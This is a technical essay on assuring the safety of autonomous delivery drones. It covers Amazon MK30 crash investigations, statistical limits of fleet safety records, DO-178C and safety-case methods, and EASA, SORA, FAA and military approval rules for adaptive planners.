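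Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries a fuller account by Bloomberg. Faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing, and the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. The previous model also had two switches that closed on contact with the ground, and its software required two of three sensors to agree that it had landed. Amazon denied that the switches would have prevented the crashes and said it now combines several sensor inputs. The role of rain is also disputed, because FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area.

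To catch this fault before flight, testers would have had to feed the updated software false ground readings while the simulated drone was high in the air. In flight, a monitor would have had to block the shutdown unless an independent measurement, such as air pressure, confirmed that the drone was near the ground. The crashes also show why failures in a fleet may not be independent, because both drones were running the same software in the same weather.

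The next accident happened during a test of the contingency landing. When the MK30 meets an unexpected hazard, it switches to vertical flight and looks for a clear landing spot with its sensors. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), testers in February 2025 put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, but hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

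The staged programme worked as intended here, because the failure happened on a closed range. A monitor would have had to check that the way down was clear before the drone began to descend, then keep the motors off after it landed. A test with only the cart or only the other drone might have missed the problem.

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's factual account, available through the search tool NTSB Reports (2025), gives this sequence:

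- 06:58: ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions.
- 07:30 to 08:00: workers raise the crane.
- 09:49: the first drone hits it.
- 09:56: the second drone departs.
- 09:58: the second drone hits the crane, which is no longer moving.

The planned route was about 200 ft (61 m) above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 ft (60 m). Amazon said its review had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that the company planned to change its procedures instead. Both flights would have passed a check against the morning's scan. To prevent the first collision, the drone would have had to detect the crane itself, or the operator would have needed a more recent survey. The second collision was easier to prevent, because the operator had about seven minutes to stop departures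 on that route after the first drone hit the crane.

Two more MK30s struck cables while climbing away from customers' homes. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable and made a contingency landing. The NTSB decided not to investigate. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that it lost a propeller, came down on a neighbour's roof and got tangled in power lines. Carmody (2026) reports in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* that nobody on the ground was hurt. The FAA is investigating, so the cause is not yet established.

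For both flights, a monitor would have had to detect a thin cable above the drone or keep the drone within a column of air already found to be clear. Tests would need cables at many heights and in different light, with gusts pushing the drone sideways as it climbs.

Investigators have not publicly traced any of these accidents to the way the software ranked its plans. Several involved wrong or missing information about the drone's height or surroundings. A plan checker that relied on the same information could have approved the same actions.

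### What the largest fleets have recorded

The drone delivery company Zipline has published the largest record. Its *Safety Facts* reports more than 130 million autonomous miles (209 million km) since 2016 without a serious injury. Drone News Africa (2026) gives a company estimate that 70 million miles took more than 120 years of flight time. At the same average speed, 130 million miles is about 2 million hours, so even ten years of flying by this fleet falls short of the three million hours in the calculation above. With 2 million hours, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.5 serious injuries per million hours.

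Zipline compares its record with the same distance driven on US roads, which results in nearly 100 injuries and at least one death on average. The difference in injuries is far too large to be due to chance, although cars carry people who can be hurt and delivery drones do not. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because a fleet that killed one person per 130 million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of flying that far without a death.

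A record with no injuries is also weak evidence of how often the planner or aircraft fails. If one crash in 1,000 seriously injures somebody, such a record would be consistent with as many as 3,000 crashes. The proportion of crashes that cause serious injury depends on the aircraft's design, so one company's record cannot substitute for another's. DroneXL lists Zipline's newer drone at 55 lb (25 kg) empty, with a parachute, and the MK30 at 78 lb (35 kg), with no recovery system. Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company and has made over a million deliveries, relies on a very light airframe.

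Nobody outside Amazon can calculate its drones' accident rate, because the company's record lacks the number of flights or hours flown. FLYING reported in November 2025 that Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023.

Future use may also far exceed past use. Zipline is seeking approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. The company had made 2.5 million deliveries by July, according to Popa (2026), in *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*, and at 130,000 a day it would match that total in 19 days. In slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, Zipline reports no injuries in 2.3 million flights. The upper bound from that record is 1.3 injuries per million flights, which would mean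 about one injury every six days at 130,000 flights a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

Operators can learn faster from events that happen more often, such as contingency landings or interventions by a monitor. Suppose a fleet flying 1,000 hours a day normally has one contingency landing every 100 hours, or 70 a week. If an update doubles the rate, the operator will see about 140 in the first week, long before it could detect a change from injuries. This works only for faults that produce such warnings, unlike the December 2024 crashes, in which the software switched off the drones' motors as they were coming in to land.

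## Safety cases and approval by regulators

Before a delivery drone can fly over a town, its operator has to persuade a regulator that the proofs, simulations and flight hours show it is acceptably safe. Aviation has an established way of doing this for software, but it suits software that follows fixed rules much better than adaptive planners.

### The traditional route

Engineers first classify each hazard by its worst likely effect, which sets an assurance level for any software that could cause the hazard. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, lists the objectives developers have to meet, with 71 at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

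Most of these objectives concern the path from requirements to code. Developers write requirements, refine them until a programmer can work from them, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests ran, because untested code may do something the requirements don't call for.

The coverage measure gets stricter as the level rises. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B every decision must also come out both ways. At level A the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a drone returns home if its battery is low or its link is down, provided it is airborne. The three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

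| Battery low | Link down | Airborne | Drone returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no |

The first and third rows differ only in the battery, the first and fourth only in whether the drone is airborne, and the second and third only in the link. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024, which makes the method practical for large rule sets.

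A planner meets some of these objectives and not others:

| What DO-178C asks for | Fixed rule set | Adaptive planner |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that a test can check | Each rule specifies its response | Engineers can require properties, such as keeping the energy reserve, but not particular routes |
| Code that developers can trace to requirements | Each branch carries out a rule | Possible for the search code, but not for settings the planner has learned |
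| Tests with a known correct result | The rule supplies it | Many different routes may be acceptable |
| Full code coverage | Shows that tests have triggered every rule | One calm flight may achieve it |
| A known worst-case running time | Short and easy to bound | Depends on the situation unless a cut-off stops the search |

The medical-delivery planner could complete much of this approval route because its code never changes. A learned policy is harder to approve this way because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, developers infer its functions from data instead of writing them from requirements. A planner that learns in flight is the hardest to approve this way.

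In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) argues that adaptive systems are hard to certify because the software standard addresses correctness rather than safety. Engineers analyse safety using a description of the system, and the standard then ensures that the code matches that description exactly. Adaptive systems deliberately leave some behaviour to be determined in flight, so no complete description exists for the code to match. Rushby proposes checking whether the software preserves safety instead.

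### Making the argument explicit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Rushby's account, all assurance depends on such arguments, but standards usually list only the evidence and leave the claims and reasoning unstated. This makes it hard to tell whether the evidence is adequate. For instance, if requirements-based tests leave some code unexecuted, the tests may be poor or the requirements may be incomplete. In a safety case, the developer must state which claim the test coverage supports, and independent assessors then judge the argument.

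For an adaptive system, much depends on when it adapts. If it adapts all the time, Rushby wants strong evidence, such as a proof that the aircraft is safe for any values of the learned parameters. Learning can then affect only performance. If it adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise be lost, the evidence can be weaker, but the monitor that switches the adaptive mode on becomes critical. In simplified form, the bound on the risk is

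f c₁ P₁ + (1 − f) c₂ P₂

Here f is the share of flights that need the adaptive mode, c₁ is the loss from failing to adapt when needed, and c₂ is the loss from adapting when nothing is wrong. P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes missed triggers, and P₂ is the probability that it has a flaw that causes false triggers. If one flight in 10,000 needs the adaptive mode and the two losses are equal, a flaw that causes false triggers counts about 10,000 times as heavily as an equally likely flaw that causes missed triggers.

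An accident on 12 May 1997 shows how a false trigger can happen. The crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when they lost their flight displays. The aircraft's fault-detection system had reset the displays because it treated a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible.

Rushby also argues that a monitor should check the assumptions behind the safety case, because individual software requirements are too narrow to reveal problems in the whole system. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped when some of its fuel tanks ran low. The aircraft had two fuel computers and gave control to the one that seemed healthier, but that computer could not send commands. The backups never started because the computers reported that at least one of the two was still working. On the example drone,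 this monitor would compare the deceleration in each stop with the 5 m/s² that the safety case assumes.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (2022), known as SACE, turns the approach into a step-by-step process. It begins with the operating context instead of the components. Developers define where the system will work, identify situations there in which its decisions could cause harm, and decide what safe behaviour would be in each. They derive requirements from this, show that the design meets them, and analyse failures. They also have to show what happens when the system leaves its intended context, which matters for a planner that may meet unforeseen weather. A companion guide, AMLAS, covers machine-learning components. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal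 and Sze, 2024), also from York, examines the use of drones in mines, where they can enter places too hazardous for people.

### A safety case for the example drone

A safety case starts from a top claim about a particular use. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a safety case for a system that decides whether small drones may fly. The top claim is that the drone "can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions". For the example drone, the claim might be that it can deliver parcels in one suburb, in winds of up to 8 m/s, while seriously injuring someone less than once in a million flight hours.

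Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are right: a drone that respects them is very unlikely to hurt anyone | Hazard analysis, measured stopping distances and energy use | A heavy parcel that weakens braking |
| The monitor enforces the limits whatever the planner proposes | Proof of the plan checker, tests with deliberate faults, a braking threshold of 56 m at 20 m/s | A position error that also misleads the planner |
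| The planner seldom needs overruling | Searches for failures in simulation, interventions counted in flight | A software update that changes its habits |
| The drone flies only in the conditions assumed | Wind forecasts and measurements, ground surveys, airspace data | An obstacle that has appeared since the survey |

The third sub-claim matters for safety because every emergency landing carries some risk. Without it, the drone could stay within all its limits and still make repeated emergency landings in people's gardens.

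The claim about operating conditions is the weakest. The planner and the monitor both rely on the survey, so neither would detect that a route passes through a crane put up after the survey. Amazon's drones hit such a crane in Arizona in 2025. An obstacle sensor would help, but the safety case would then need evidence that the sensor can detect a crane's thin steelwork from more than 56 m away.

Assessors can use rough probabilities to find where more work would help. Suppose they put the chance that a sub-claim is false at 1% each for the limits, monitor and planner, and 10% for the conditions. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 13%. Reducing the monitor's figure to 0.1% lowers this upper bound only to 12.1%, while reducing the figure for the conditions to 5% lowers it to 8%.

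*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2022) adds a model of barriers to the safety argument. A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm, such as a geofence or a parachute. The model shows which barriers stand between a given hazard and an injury, and the argument gives reasons for trusting each one.

A safety case can also be built on three properties, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) does for a surveillance drone running ArduCopter, ArduPilot's software for multirotors. Intent means that the specification captures what people want, correctness means that the system meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything the system does beyond the specification is harmless. Innocuity is the hardest to show for an adaptive planner, because the planner can produce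 behaviour that nobody specified.

### Arguing for a decision already made

Critics of safety cases object that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case for this type of aircraft had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. The engineer Nancy Leveson calls this confirmation bias and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. A company that has already bought a fleet of drones is under similar pressure to find them safe.

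Rushby accepts part of the objection. Large arguments can look plausible and still contain flaws, and John Knight of the University of Virginia found errors in several published examples. Prescriptive standards at least guarantee a minimum of work. But abandoning safety cases would leave the reasoning that links evidence to safety unwritten, so nobody could check it.

One reply is to make searching for defeaters part of the method. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence, like those in the last column of the drone's table. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* sorts them into categories that reviewers can use in their search. This comes close to what Leveson wants, provided that the reviewers do not depend on the project going ahead.

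Software can also check an argument's logic. Rushby used an automated solver to check a safety claim about a pair of computers that monitor each other. The solver could not confirm the claim until he added three assumptions, including that the computers' outputs would differ if both failed. That would be a bold assumption for two computers running the same code. A tool can expose such an assumption but cannot establish whether it is true, so a purely logical check would not have caught the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

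### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the drone and its surroundings at the time of writing. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* warns that the safety case's assumptions may stop being true once the drone is in service, and points to dynamic safety cases, which use operational data to update the confidence in each claim.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, do this for an aircraft that taxies by itself. They derive indicators from the risk model behind the safety case, measure them in operation and use the results to revise the risk estimate. For the example drone, one indicator could be how often the monitor overrides the planner. If the safety case implies ten interventions a day across the fleet, 20 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so such a day would be a good reason to re-examine the claim about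 the planner.

Other researchers have worked on the same problem for particular systems, as in *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan, Shahbeigi and colleagues, 2024). *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the safety case to the software operators already use to watch the vehicle.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of the upkeep of an assurance case. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A supervising controller slows it when the dose rate passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Whenever an engineer saves the file of required properties, a program reruns a probabilistic model checker and rebuilds the corresponding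 part of the argument. Each property becomes a sub-claim, with the new result as its evidence.

In the wider design, engineers also attach notes to the claims in the safety case. A note can name the monitor for an assumption, set a minimum confidence such as 0.95, or give the estimated cost of renewing the evidence. If an assumption fails or confidence drops below the minimum, the claim is reopened. After a software update, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and focus on the critical ones.

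The researchers have built only the part that works before deployment. People still insert the notes and link the results of a second checker by hand. The program also can't supply a property that nobody has written. For a planner that changes itself in flight, the evidence would have to be renewed before the drone acts on the change, which leaves no time for human review.

### European rules for AI in aviation

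In Europe, new rules for AI now partly cover how much of this a planner needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA drafted it in response to the EU's AI Act, and its terms of reference for the work list drone manufacturers among those affected. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

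EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A planner that proposes a new route for a remote pilot to approve is at Level 1. A planner that changes the route itself while the pilot watches and can override the change is at Level 2. A planner in a fleet where one person steps in only after an alert is at Level 3.

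The November proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so the most autonomous delivery drones fall outside the proposed requirements for now. EASA (2026) published draft guidance on Level 3 for comment in June. The draft also covers reinforcement learning and AI that reasons from explicit knowledge. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi adds that, besides certifying the machine, somebody has to decide what authority an aircraft has to change its own route and who is responsible if that causes harm.

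A policy trained on data clearly counts as AI and a conventional rule set does not, but other planners are harder to classify. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of the June draft, reports that EASA counts a system as AI if it makes its own inferences from a store of knowledge. The medical-delivery planner combines a hand-written model with a search, so a developer would need to settle early with the agency whether it counts as AI.

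For systems that do count, EASA wants evidence that they perform safely within a declared range of operating conditions. This includes robustness tests, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, monitoring in service and control over which version is flying. For learned components, EASA also wants evidence about the training data. The human role must be realistic too, because EASA does not consider it enough to put a person "in the loop", and a pilot who has two seconds to reject a route is a weak safeguard.

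EASA's proposal excludes online learning in flight and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators. Soudain's *EASA Concept Paper*, the guidance the agency issued in 2024, initially accepts components trained on labelled data only below the two highest assurance levels. A drone could therefore use a learned planner supervised by a highly assured monitor, but the monitor itself could not be a learned component.

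Industry is writing a technical standard to accompany these rules. The engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard extends the usual development process to data collection and model training. The committee has limited the first edition to models that finish learning before flight, which excludes planners that continue to learn.

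### The SORA risk method

The AI rules will add to the ordinary rules for drones, which are based on the risk of the operation. In the EU, operators of medium-risk flights usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by an international group of regulators. SORA rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk to other aircraft, then combines the two ratings into a level from I to VI.

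If the example drone is less than 3 m across and serves a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk under SORA version 2.5 is 6. A parachute supported by adequate evidence lowers this to 5, which gives level IV in ordinary low-level airspace over a built-up area. Without the parachute, the drone would be at level V. EASA verifies the design at level IV and requires a type certificate, the full approval of an aircraft design, at levels V and VI.

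The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, training, procedures and weather. A declaration may be enough at low levels, while high levels require independent checks. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* notes that drone rules generally do not enforce the depth of safety assessment found in traditional aviation.

None of the objectives is specifically about planning software. They apply to the planner as part of the design, which must be reliable enough for its level, and as part of the emergency procedures. SORA also requires the drone to stay out of neighbouring areas. At the stricter levels of this requirement, developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could by themselves take the drone beyond its safety buffer. An independent system that stops the drone at the boundary can remove the need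 for the planner to meet that standard.

SORA doesn't forbid learning in flight, but an operator has to apply for a new authorisation after a significant change. If the planner's behaviour could change significantly between deliveries, the operator could not meet this requirement. The safety case would be much easier to make if the learned values were kept within a range that the original evidence covers.

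### The United States, the United Kingdom and the armed forces

US delivery companies such as Zipline and Amazon each gained permission separately to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, as certified air carriers with exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones of up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) flying no higher than 400 ft (122 m). Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. The drone would largely fly itself under human supervision, and it would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position.

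A planner would therefore have to keep the drone inside its approved area and away from that traffic. The accepted standards would determine how the manufacturer shows this and, in practice, whether the planner can learn in flight. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. A single approval can cover a fixed version, but assurance for software that keeps learning has to be renewed as the software changes.

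The UK Civil Aviation Authority introduced its own version of SORA in April 2025. Operators had previously submitted an operating safety case, so this was a move from a more open-ended argument towards a set list of objectives. The change makes applications easier to compare but gives operators less room to explain an unusual planner. As in the EU version, the objectives do not cover learning in flight, and a significant change needs fresh approval.

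Armed forces approve their own aircraft and can accept risks for a military purpose that a civil regulator would not. In Britain this is the job of the Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after the Nimrod review. *Drone Regulations*, by Captain Joe Dransfield, describes the authority's attempt to meet military needs for drones while keeping regulation balanced. Named senior officers are personally responsible for the risk to life, so they have to be convinced by the safety case. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on weapons with autonomous functions requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A planner that learned during a mission would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

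### Evidence of performance or evidence of design

These rules reflect a disagreement about what should count as evidence of safety. One side wants to see how the drone performs. The FAA took this approach when it certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone in 2022, relying heavily on flight tests of durability and reliability instead of examining every component in detail. This approach suits planning systems because nobody has to explain each decision. According to mefby, EASA's June draft moves slightly in the same direction. It proposes lowering a system's required assurance by one level if the system clearly makes operations safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

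Others want to know why the drone behaves as it does. EASA's November proposal partly meets this demand, because its requirements cover transparency and human oversight (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). NASA (2024) sets out the evidence that developers of learned components would need, focusing on networks that no longer change after training. Evidence about design can reveal a fault before any drone has met the conditions that trigger it.

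How well flight performance alone can demonstrate safety depends on the risk of the operation. SORA's levels correspond to target rates for losing control of the drone: one per 1,000 flight hours at level III, one per 10,000 at level IV and one per million at level VI. A fleet flying 1,000 hours a day would need about three days without a failure to demonstrate the level III rate, a month for level IV and eight years for level VI.

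Over farmland, an operator could fly the planner for enough hours to show that it meets the target, and could do so again after each update. At level IV, a fleet with monthly updates would finish collecting its evidence just as the next version arrived. Over a dense city, the operator cannot fly enough hours and has to rely on evidence about the design.
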